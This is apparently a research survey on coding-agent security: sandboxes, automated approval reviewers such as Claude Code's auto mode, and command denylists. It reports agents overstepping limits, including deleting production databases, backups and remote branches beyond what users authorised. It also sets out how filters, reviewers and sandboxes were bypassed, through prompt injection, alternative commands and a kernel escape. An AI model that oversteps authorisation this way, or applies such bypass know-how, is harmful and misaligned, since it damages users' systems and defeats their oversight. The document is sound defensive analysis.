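A sandbox is meant to protect the user even after the model has been fooled, so the difficulty of fooling the model is a weak reason to leave a flaw in the sandbox. Google is right that the attack requires the developer to open the project and the model to follow the hidden instructions, which the best current models usually don't do. But Anthropic assumes that a typical Claude Code user installs software from untrusted sources several times a week, and the developers of Cursor and Codex fixed flaws that generally needed a similar prompt injection.

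Cohen and colleagues go too far when they argue that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place". A sandbox that blocks private files and unknown websites still prevents a good deal of harm, even if the agent can plant something harmful in the project. No sandbox could remove that risk entirely, because Ana will eventually run the web shop her agent has written, and malicious code could be anywhere in it.

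The flaws they found were worse than this unavoidable risk because the planted files could run automatically, before Ana could look at them. Developers can prevent much of this. Cohen and colleagues recommend that products run helper programs under the same limits as the agent, ask for approval when the agent changes a file that can start other programs, and record which files came from the agent. Pillar sells a product that does this kind of tracking, but developers can follow the first two recommendations without it.

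### Which parts failed

Anthropic found that the standard components in its products held up, including gVisor, seccomp (a Linux feature that filters programs' requests to the kernel) and the virtual machine software. The failures were in software Anthropic had written around them, such as the proxy that approved uploads to Anthropic's own servers. The company advises other developers to be wary of custom components, because the standard ones have survived years of attacks.

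The flaws in other companies' products mostly fit this account. Seatbelt enforced Antigravity's rules correctly, but the rules were too permissive. Docker Sandboxes applied an old approval to new software. Cursor's extensions trusted files that the agent could change. In each case the isolation layer worked, but something next to it let the agent do more than the user expected.

This pattern may be somewhat biased, because researchers who test a coding agent naturally start with its newest code, where flaws are easier to find, and most never try to break the kernel underneath. Vercel gave them a reason to try by setting aside up to $1 million for people who could escape Vercel Sandbox, as *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August. The challenge covered the sandbox's network firewall and its small virtual machines, which give each customer's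 code a separate Linux kernel.

The challenge led to the discovery of a serious flaw in Linux. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that code in one of Vercel's virtual machines could read small pieces of the host computer's memory. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai demonstrated this on Vercel's live service. On test machines set up like Vercel's, Yibelo also crashed the host and took full control of it. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets.

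The flaw was in the host's networking code, which had to handle traffic from every virtual machine on the computer, and not in the virtual machine software. Yibelo's firm found no mistake in how Vercel had set that software up. Other cloud companies rely on the same layer of Linux, so Vercel considered the flaw a risk to shared infrastructure generally. Linux's developers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and added a check at five places in the code. The check's author described it as an extra layer of defence rather than a complete repair.

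Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reasoning in its search, while people directed the work and confirmed the results on real systems. If AI makes such searches easier, mature software may prove to have more flaws than its record suggests. To exploit the flaw the team found, an attacker must already be running code inside a virtual machine. Any customer of a public service that runs agents' code can do that, and so can anyone who takes over a customer's agent.

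## 2026: approval passes from the user to an automated reviewer

A sandbox removes many approval prompts, but an agent still needs permission to push code, change a cloud service or reach a new website. In early coding agents, only the user could give that permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August, Anthropic was reporting 97%.

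### Why people approve almost everything

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most prompts are for harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, which is stronger evidence that they approve prompts without reading them, although people also reject plans as a matter of taste.

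Independent research supports the idea of approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had grown less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

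Many users had also reduced the number of approval prompts they saw. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

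A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For those users, an automated reviewer would replace no review at all.

### What runs without review

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. In this mode, an automated reviewer decides whether to approve actions in place of the user. It reviews only the actions that remain after Claude Code has applied the user's own rules and then let some routine actions through.

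The user's refuse rules and narrow allow rules, such as one for running the tests, still apply. Claude Code suspends allow rules that would permit almost anything, including those for interpreters, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. It identifies these rules using a list that Anthropic expects to be incomplete.

Read-only actions and edits to files in the project also run without review. Anthropic reasoned that review would slow down routine coding and that users can inspect edits afterwards through version control. *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation as of late 2026, adds two exceptions. Writes to certain protected files go to the reviewer, and Claude Code asks the user the first time its file tools try to read outside the project.

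The reviewer checks most other actions, including running shell commands, making web requests and handing tasks to subagents. Its instructions list actions to block, such as sending private data to outsiders, deleting cloud storage in bulk and disabling security logs.

### What the reviewer is shown

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes all of the agent's explanations and tool results.

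Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent could produce a persuasive but wrong argument, such as that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It left out the tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the passwords for Ana's web shop to an outside address "for validation". The agent may be fooled, but the reviewer doesn't receive the file. It sees a command that sends passwords to a stranger, which doesn't match Ana's request to fix a test.

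The reviewer did worse on a set of real mistakes when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. When it had only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones of any version tested, but it blocked things users had plainly requested.

A drawback of this design is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

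A separate detector scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. To succeed, an attacker has to fool the agent despite any warning and get it to choose an action the reviewer accepts as part of the user's task.

### Two stages, and a way back to the user

The reviewer works in two stages to save time and money. In the first, the model is instructed to answer only yes or no and to lean towards blocking. Most actions pass this stage. If the model flags an action, it receives the same text again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

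When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Automated runs often have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when the run reached the limit. By late 2026, Claude Code refused the action but let the agent continue, so an agent that keeps trying now gets more attempts.

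Users can also set limits in conversation. If Ana writes "don't push", the reviewer treats that as a reason to block any push. But Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule, and it can drop the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a refuse rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

### The error rates of March 2026

A reviewer can err by allowing a harmful action (a miss) or blocking a harmless one (a false block). Anthropic measured false blocks on ordinary work by its own staff, and misses on two sets of harmful actions.

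| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions the first has flagged, so it can only overturn blocks. This reduces false blocks but lets through more actions that should have been blocked.

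The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic called "the honest number", comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer let through about nine. If the actions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of missed harmful actions would be roughly 9% to 30%.

The interval also leaves out some sources of error. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set contains no harmful actions that everyone missed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to choose what the reviewer would see, which probably makes the results somewhat too favorable. The interval for the 1,000 artificial attempts is narrower, about 4% to 7%, but those attempts may not resemble what a real agent or attacker would do.

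In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared version history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned checks off, but arguably a step backwards for those who had carefully approved each action.

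### A test of 1,053 people

In August, Anthropic published evidence that few people check commands carefully before approving them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

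The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

The testers also became less attentive during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

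Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and less reason to read the prompt. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to spot than most real mistakes.

Anthropic reported the 89% without saying how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also did not give the number of different commands, which matters more for the reviewer's score than the number of testers. Still, it seems unlikely that people working on their own projects would match the reviewer, since they would have to be more than six times as good as the testers at stopping dangerous commands.

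### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and others in auto mode. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from customers who had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

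These sessions are closer to normal use than those in the study with paid testers, but the users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who works in auto mode but goes back to checking each action by hand on production systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if manual approval were just as good. The comparison also starts from flagged sessions, and the safety system may flag a different share of sessions in each mode.

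### Attacks on the reviewer

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, tried to fool the reviewer in a two-week trial for Anthropic, which nobody did in the tests above. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then shared a set of successful attacks.

Anthropic strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The updated reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

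Across both sets of attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied one of the sets, so the unseen attacks are the better test. If misses on those also started at 12%, they would have fallen to about 8%, which is half of the original 12% plus 2% of the other 88%. Most of the improvement would then have carried over to new attacks.

Apollo had to run the same attacks on both versions to compare them, so it presumably wrote the attacks before Anthropic made its changes. The retest does not show how well the stronger reviewer would resist an attacker who had studied it.

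Before Anthropic released its figures, Anthropic employee Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison. Trajectory Labs' test seemed to support this claim, with no successful attacks in 720 attempts on each of three models. But Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August 2026 the researcher Rehberger published a prompt injection that got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

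The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic called the reviewer "best-effort" and not a security guarantee, much as Cursor had described its allowlist a year earlier.

### Reviewers in other products

OpenAI released a reviewer for Codex in April 2026, about a month after auto mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent keeps the same file and network limits, and the reviewer only replaces the user in answering requests to go beyond them.

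Most of Codex's actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. OpenAI reported that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approved around 99% of the actions it received. Claude Code's supposedly careless users approved a smaller share, so an approval rate alone is a poor measure of care.

Like Cursor, Qwen Code (a coding agent from the team behind the Qwen models) has a reviewer. It has two stages and receives no tool results, like Anthropic's. Codex's reviewer receives shortened tool results and can also look things up itself, as long as it changes nothing.

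### 128 ambiguous requests

The first independent test of auto mode produced a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's own test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine tasks in April, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster or deleting old branches of a project. They made many of the requests deliberately vague. A user might name the exact job to cancel, or say only that some stale jobs "could use attention". An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change for each task.

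The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the answer key. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%. However, 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode does not review.

| Actions | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| 160 that reached the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
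| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The test's design partly caused the unreviewed edits. The simulated cloud storage kept its inventory in a file inside the project, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored objects, it edited that file instead. With most real storage services, changing a local list would delete nothing. But some teams keep the settings of live systems in project files, and an unreviewed edit to one of those files could affect the live system.

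The 70% figure is harder to explain away. In March, Anthropic had said auto mode would block actions such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up old ones. In this test, the reviewer allowed 17 of 22 forbidden branch deletions.

Ji and colleagues warned against comparing their figures directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They used a model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Changing the other six would have moved the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

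### A rule that nobody had stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November on newer versions of three products. They then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions allowed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
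|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

Each reviewer judged its own product's agent, so the rates can't be used to rank the reviewers. Claude Code's 54% is also imprecise, because its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 actions in three passes over the same 24.

With the original requests, the reviewers barely distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones. Those in Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than forbidden ones, although the differences were small enough to be chance.

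The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but did not say whose. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, which neither the reviewer nor a human stranger could have known.

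This weakens the 81% as a criticism of the reviewer's judgement, but the criticism still partly holds. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. By that standard, an unclear request to delete shared files is a reason to block, and the reviewer often failed to do so.

Neither group tested people on these tasks. A user who read the prompt might do better than the reviewer, because they would know which files were theirs.

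Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94%. However, the researchers had taken the sentences from the answer key, so the scope was always complete and correct, while real users would leave things out.

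Stronger reviewer models did not solve the problem. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests it received. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, which also raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

Some errors remained even with the scope stated. Codex's reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because the action looked small or reversible.

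Other errors came from withholding tool results from the reviewer. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier lookup. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this on nine models, using the same procedure for each. When the scope was stated, the models missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds the results to keep hostile text away from the reviewer, and Yang and colleagues did not test results that contained an injection.

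### How often agents guess

Vague requests are riskier because agents don't usually ask for clarification. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 2,208 requests with confirmations turned off. They built the tasks from real incidents, security advisories and the known behaviour of tools, then varied how clearly each request described the action and its target. In each of the five combinations of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The agents were barely more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would affect other people or be irreversible.

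Such a mistake can be serious. In 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a test system for PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. Nobody had limited the agent to the test system, and it deleted the company's production database and backups.

### Damage the command doesn't reveal

Auto mode can also allow a harmful command when the user's request is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which it allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a program that was supposed to deploy a project also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three of its tables. The user had authorised each command but not the damage, which was not apparent from the command's text.

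The researchers addressed this by running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the file shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command without reading the program. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. A command that changes a live service on somebody else's computer would be harder to test this way.

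### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

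Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law are an exception, as are automated runs. In the latest versions, an automated run starts in manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

Companies that adopted auto mode kept some older guardrails. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, still block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings, according to Vorwerck. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

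The reviewer has also taken over decisions about the sandbox. When a sandboxed command needs internet access in auto mode, the agent lists the required sites, and the reviewer judges them together with the command. If the reviewer approves, Claude Code opens those sites for that command alone. The operating system still enforces the limit, but a mistaken approval can now give a harmful command the connection it needs.

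## June 2026: command filters measured across projects and products

Some teams that let an automated reviewer handle approvals put a denylist of commands they never want an agent to run in front of it. The 2025 advisories covered specific products misreading specific commands. Chen and Lin tested the lists themselves, assuming that the harness applies every rule perfectly and measuring whether the list would stop what its author wanted to stop.

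The study tested 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects, containing 13,332 rules in total, or about eight per list. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that blocked one way of performing it left another way open.

### Commands and operations

One project in the collection had six rules to protect its `.env` files, where programmers keep settings and often passwords. Each rule blocked a common program for displaying or searching text if the command named such a file. The rules did not cover other programs on the same computer that people mostly use for something else but that can also print a file's contents.

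The rules described commands, but the people who wrote them cared about what the commands did. Chen and Lin formalize this distinction between rules and operations. A rule r(c, a) is true or false for a command c with arguments a, and a denylist L blocks the command if any of its rules is true. An operation is a function o: S → S, where S is the set of possible machine states. A command performs o if running the command in state s leaves the machine in state o(s).

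For a particular machine, let P(o) be every combination of command and arguments that performs o, and let B(L) be every combination that L blocks. The study's main terms then have these meanings:

| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| L blocks o | L blocks at least one way of performing o | P(o) ∩ B(L) ≠ ∅ |
| L fully blocks o | L blocks o and leaves no way open | P(o) ∩ B(L) ≠ ∅ and P(o) ⊆ B(L) |
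| L incompletely blocks o | L blocks o but leaves at least one way open | P(o) ∩ B(L) ≠ ∅ and P(o) ⊈ B(L) |
| Bypass | A way of performing o that L leaves open, although it blocks another | A member of P(o) outside B(L) |

A list is fragile if it blocks some ways of performing an operation but not others. Such a list can be bypassed using a program's documented features, without a software flaw.

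A list does not count as fragile just because it ignores an operation altogether. For instance, the `.env` list lets the agent read the project's README file, which its authors presumably never wanted to prevent. Chen and Lin did not interview the lists' authors, so they inferred what each author wanted to block from what the list blocks.

This can make a list look worse than it is. Chen and Lin do not treat running code as a separate operation, so they count a rule against a programming language as an attempt to block the file operations its programs can perform. A team that blocks Python because its project uses another language could therefore count as trying and failing to prevent file deletion. If another team wants to stop its agent from deleting whole folders but allows it to delete single files, those single-file deletions could count as bypasses.

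### How the search worked

Chen and Lin studied seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. They left out network activity, which would have required simulated servers.

To find which programs on a standard Linux installation could perform each operation, their tool, ShellSieve, gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 each program's help text and manual, along with any entry for it in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers misuse. The model suggested arguments that might make the program perform one of the operations on its own.

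Language models sometimes invent options, so ShellSieve ran every suggestion in a sandbox and checked the result. It tested whether a command could read a file by putting a random string in a new file and looking for that string in the output. It tested deletion by checking whether the file was gone. When a test failed, the model received the error messages and could revise its suggestion up to five times.

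ShellSieve analysed the commands on each denylist in the same way to find which operations the list blocked, then compared the two sets of results. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25.

Every reported bypass had worked in the sandbox, so few should be false alarms. The model probably missed other bypasses, so the lists may have more gaps than the study found.

### What the lists left out

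To close the gaps, authors would have to add a great many commands:

| Operation | Commands to add, on average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200 and 222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63 and 180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5 and 106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38 and 58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27 and 40 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 11 | 7 and 12 |
| Change a file's permissions | 3 | 1 and 13 |

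Fully blocking every operation that a list covers would take 180 more commands on average, and up to 603. That average is lower than the figure for reading alone because many lists do not cover reading. They most often cover deletion.

A team with eight rules is unlikely to write 200 more. If it did, the rules would block many programs the agent needs for ordinary work, and newly installed software could still open another gap.

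For every operation, more than 46% of the lists for each of the three agents in the study (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) were fragile. Projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars did best on four of the seven operations, but only 11 lists came from such projects, too few for a firm comparison. Of the 1,709 lists, 1,629 came from projects with fewer than 100 stars, so the results mainly describe small projects.

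Professional developers miss commands too. Claude Code's auto mode uses a list to suspend risky allow rules. Chen and Lin identified 19 entries on it, covering programming languages, package managers and shells, but the list omitted a standard text-processing tool that can also start a shell. A user with a broad allow rule for that tool could let the agent run almost anything without review. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic, and the report was still under review when they wrote.

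The study has three other limits. Chen and Lin tested one Linux image, Debian 13.5 with its default tools, and a Mac or a programmer's own laptop would have different programs. They covered only files, so the figures don't measure how well lists stop an agent from sending data out. They also assumed perfect matching, so parsing errors in real products add to the gaps they found.

They also did not measure how often a gap leads to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers some evidence from 290 reports. Filters that judged a command's text instead of its effect contributed to 52 of them. In 77 reports, which may overlap with those 52, a rule on the agent's file tools did not cover the shell. However, 83 of the 290 reports described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

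### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three possible reasons for the gaps. The simplest is that the people who write the filters do not know the commands exist. If so, obscure commands should get past the filters more often than popular ones. Using Debian's figures on which software people install, Chen and Lin found this pattern for most operations, but popularity made almost no difference for deletion.

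This test is less direct than it looks, because a command counted as a bypass if it got past at least one list. With so many lists, almost any command that can perform an operation will probably get past one of them. The pattern may therefore partly reflect what obscure commands can do, not only what list authors know.

Another possible reason is that authors deliberately leave multi-purpose commands off their lists because their agents need them. The 35 commands that could perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists each, compared with 281 for the 109 commands that could perform only one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the effect size is small by the usual convention. A command that can do more also has more chances to get past a list, even if every omission is accidental, so the difference does not show that the omissions are deliberate.

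Chen and Lin concluded that filter authors mostly miss commands with well-documented uses, and rejected their third explanation, that authors overlook commands whose dangerous use is hidden. They checked each command against a popular set of short help pages that list its most common uses. Among commands whose page mentioned the operation, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the rest.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages alone, because the second group may be much larger. For reading, the rates were 45.0% and 15.3%. If 100 pages mentioned reading and 1,000 did not, 45 bypasses would be documented and 153 undocumented. The third explanation may therefore matter more than Chen and Lin thought.

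The reasons call for different remedies. A team can add a forgotten command to its filter, but it can't ban a program that its agent uses every day.

### Adversa's survey of eleven agents

Even a complete list fails if the text the filter checks differs from the command that Bash runs. In June 2026, the security company Adversa AI published a survey of eleven open-source agents. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reported that ten of them had this gap. The eleventh, Continue, closed most of it. Security Affairs' *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* listed the other ten, which included Hermes, OpenCode, OpenHands and SWE-agent. The agents had about 548,000 GitHub stars between them.

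Adversa started the survey after finding a way past the filter in Hermes, which compared each command with 30 dangerous patterns. Continue instead breaks a command into its parts and puts them in a standard form before judging them. It asks the user when it can't determine whether a command is safe. Continue ran none of Adversa's 21 disguised commands without permission, and it also withheld automatic approval from 12 plainly destructive ones.

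Continue could still miss a command inside quoted text, and it did not fully account for options that make a harmless program destructive. To catch all such options, a filter would need an accurate description of every option of every program on the machine. Multi-purpose commands cause the same difficulty for denylists.

According to SecurityWeek, an attack could work only if the model followed the hidden instructions and the user had either turned on automatic execution or switched the sandbox to run commands locally. The ten agents were also not equally exposed. SWE-agent, for instance, relies on a container for protection rather than on its blocklist.

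As a stopgap until developers could adopt a design like Continue's, Adversa suggested starting the agent with a substitute home folder, so that programs would not find the user's keys in the usual place. This reduces what an agent comes across by accident. But the real home folder remains on the disk, and a command that gives its full path can still reach it.

### Parsing a command before judging it

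Parsing shell commands is not enough to block dangerous ones. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode's July 2026 release parsed every shell command, but by default it allowed almost everything inside the project and had no list of dangerous commands.

OpenCode uses its parser mainly to keep permissions narrow. If a user chooses "always allow" for a command that saves changes in Git, the permission covers only that kind of Git command. A table of about 130 entries lists how many words identify each command. OpenCode also works out which files some commands refer to, and asks the user before running one that would access files outside the project.

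Other designs combine a parser with an allowlist. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that splits a line into separate commands and takes the program name at the start of each. The line runs without approval only if every program name is on the allowlist. Otherwise, the framework asks the user.

Before that prompt appears, a language model checks for signs of a disguised command, and the framework can then add a warning or refuse the command. The framework's developers acknowledge that the model misses some cases. The allowlist rule checks only program names, so a permitted program run with a harmful option would pass.

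OpenHands runs several checks on each action and uses the most severe result. If a check breaks, OpenHands treats the action as high risk, which leads to an unnecessary prompt or refusal. A simpler design might let the command through.

### How well filters stop accidents

The best argument for keeping filters is that most known harm has not involved an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Attacks may make up a larger share than this, since some victims never notice them.

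The researchers rebuilt many of the incidents offline and gave five current models the same tasks. Each reconstruction contained the hazard blamed in the original report, and nearly all had a matching version without it. Agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it.

The researchers then added defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. One group was checks on the agent's tools, including allowlists, denylists, restricted credentials and spending limits. The researchers also wrote variants of some incidents to get around the defences, usually by changing the form of an action while keeping its effect.

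| Model | Harmful sessions with tool checks | Harmful sessions with the same kind of checks, altered incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3 of 144 (2%) | 7 of 69 (10%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6 of 154 (4%) | 17 of 76 (22%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 144 (5%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5 of 144 (3%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 of 144 (3%) | 30 of 69 (43%) |

Across the five models, harm rose from about 4% of sessions on the original incidents to 28% on the altered versions. The 4% figure probably overstates how well command filters work, because the defences included restricted credentials, which are a form of containment, and whoever designed each defence already knew what had gone wrong. The two columns also cover different sets of incidents, because the researchers altered only 25 of the 62 they had defended against. Still, the results fit Chen and Lin's distinction,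 since a check on the form of an action works much less well once the form changes.

A filter can stop an accident only if the command looks dangerous. A single rule could have blocked the command Claude Code used to remove DataTalks.Club's production systems, because that command's only purpose is to destroy the cloud resources a tool manages.

The loss of SaaStr's production database in July 2025 would have been harder to prevent this way. In the researchers' reconstruction, Replit's coding agent wipes the database by running the project's tests, which use live data. No sensible denylist would stop a coding agent from running tests. Acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder, was the most common cause of real harm, accounting for 23 of the 72 incidents.

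Dangerous-looking commands can also be harmless. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that each deleted a table from a production database while helping to fix bugs. Both were temporary tables that the developers had just created and planned to rebuild. A command to delete the customer records would have differed only in the table's name.

### What filters cost, and where they help

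A short denylist is quick to write, adds almost no delay, and gives the same result for the same command every time, so a team can test it. Codex makes testing easier. Each rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rules.

More careful filters take a lot of work to build and maintain. Hermes has an approval module of 3,200 lines, according to Barbaste and colleagues, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counted 122 default rules and 5,600 lines of code in the filter for VS Code's Copilot. Pi, another open-source agent, has no built-in command checks but offers an example filter of about 80 lines. Its developers worry that users would mistake a partial sandbox for a security boundary.

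*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes a blocklist in which each pattern comes from a known kind of incident. One pattern blocks commands that download a script and run it immediately, as in the 2021 attack on Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Another blocks writes to locations from which programs start automatically, which Madatha connects with the 2024 back door in the compression software XZ Utils.

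The checks run before each shell command in Claude Code and Cursor, and Cursor refuses the command if the check itself fails. After an agent edits files, a second scan examines the added lines, and the work can't move to the next stage until the scan finds nothing wrong. Madatha tested the system with deliberate violations, but did not measure whether it prevents new attacks or gets in developers' way. The patterns still match the text of commands, so they are most useful against attackers who reuse old methods and agents that make the same mistakes.

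A filter works better when it refuses commands it can't confidently classify as safe. Asking the user instead helps only partly, because users rarely say no. In an automated run, the filter can refuse every uncertain command, but some legitimate tasks will then fail.

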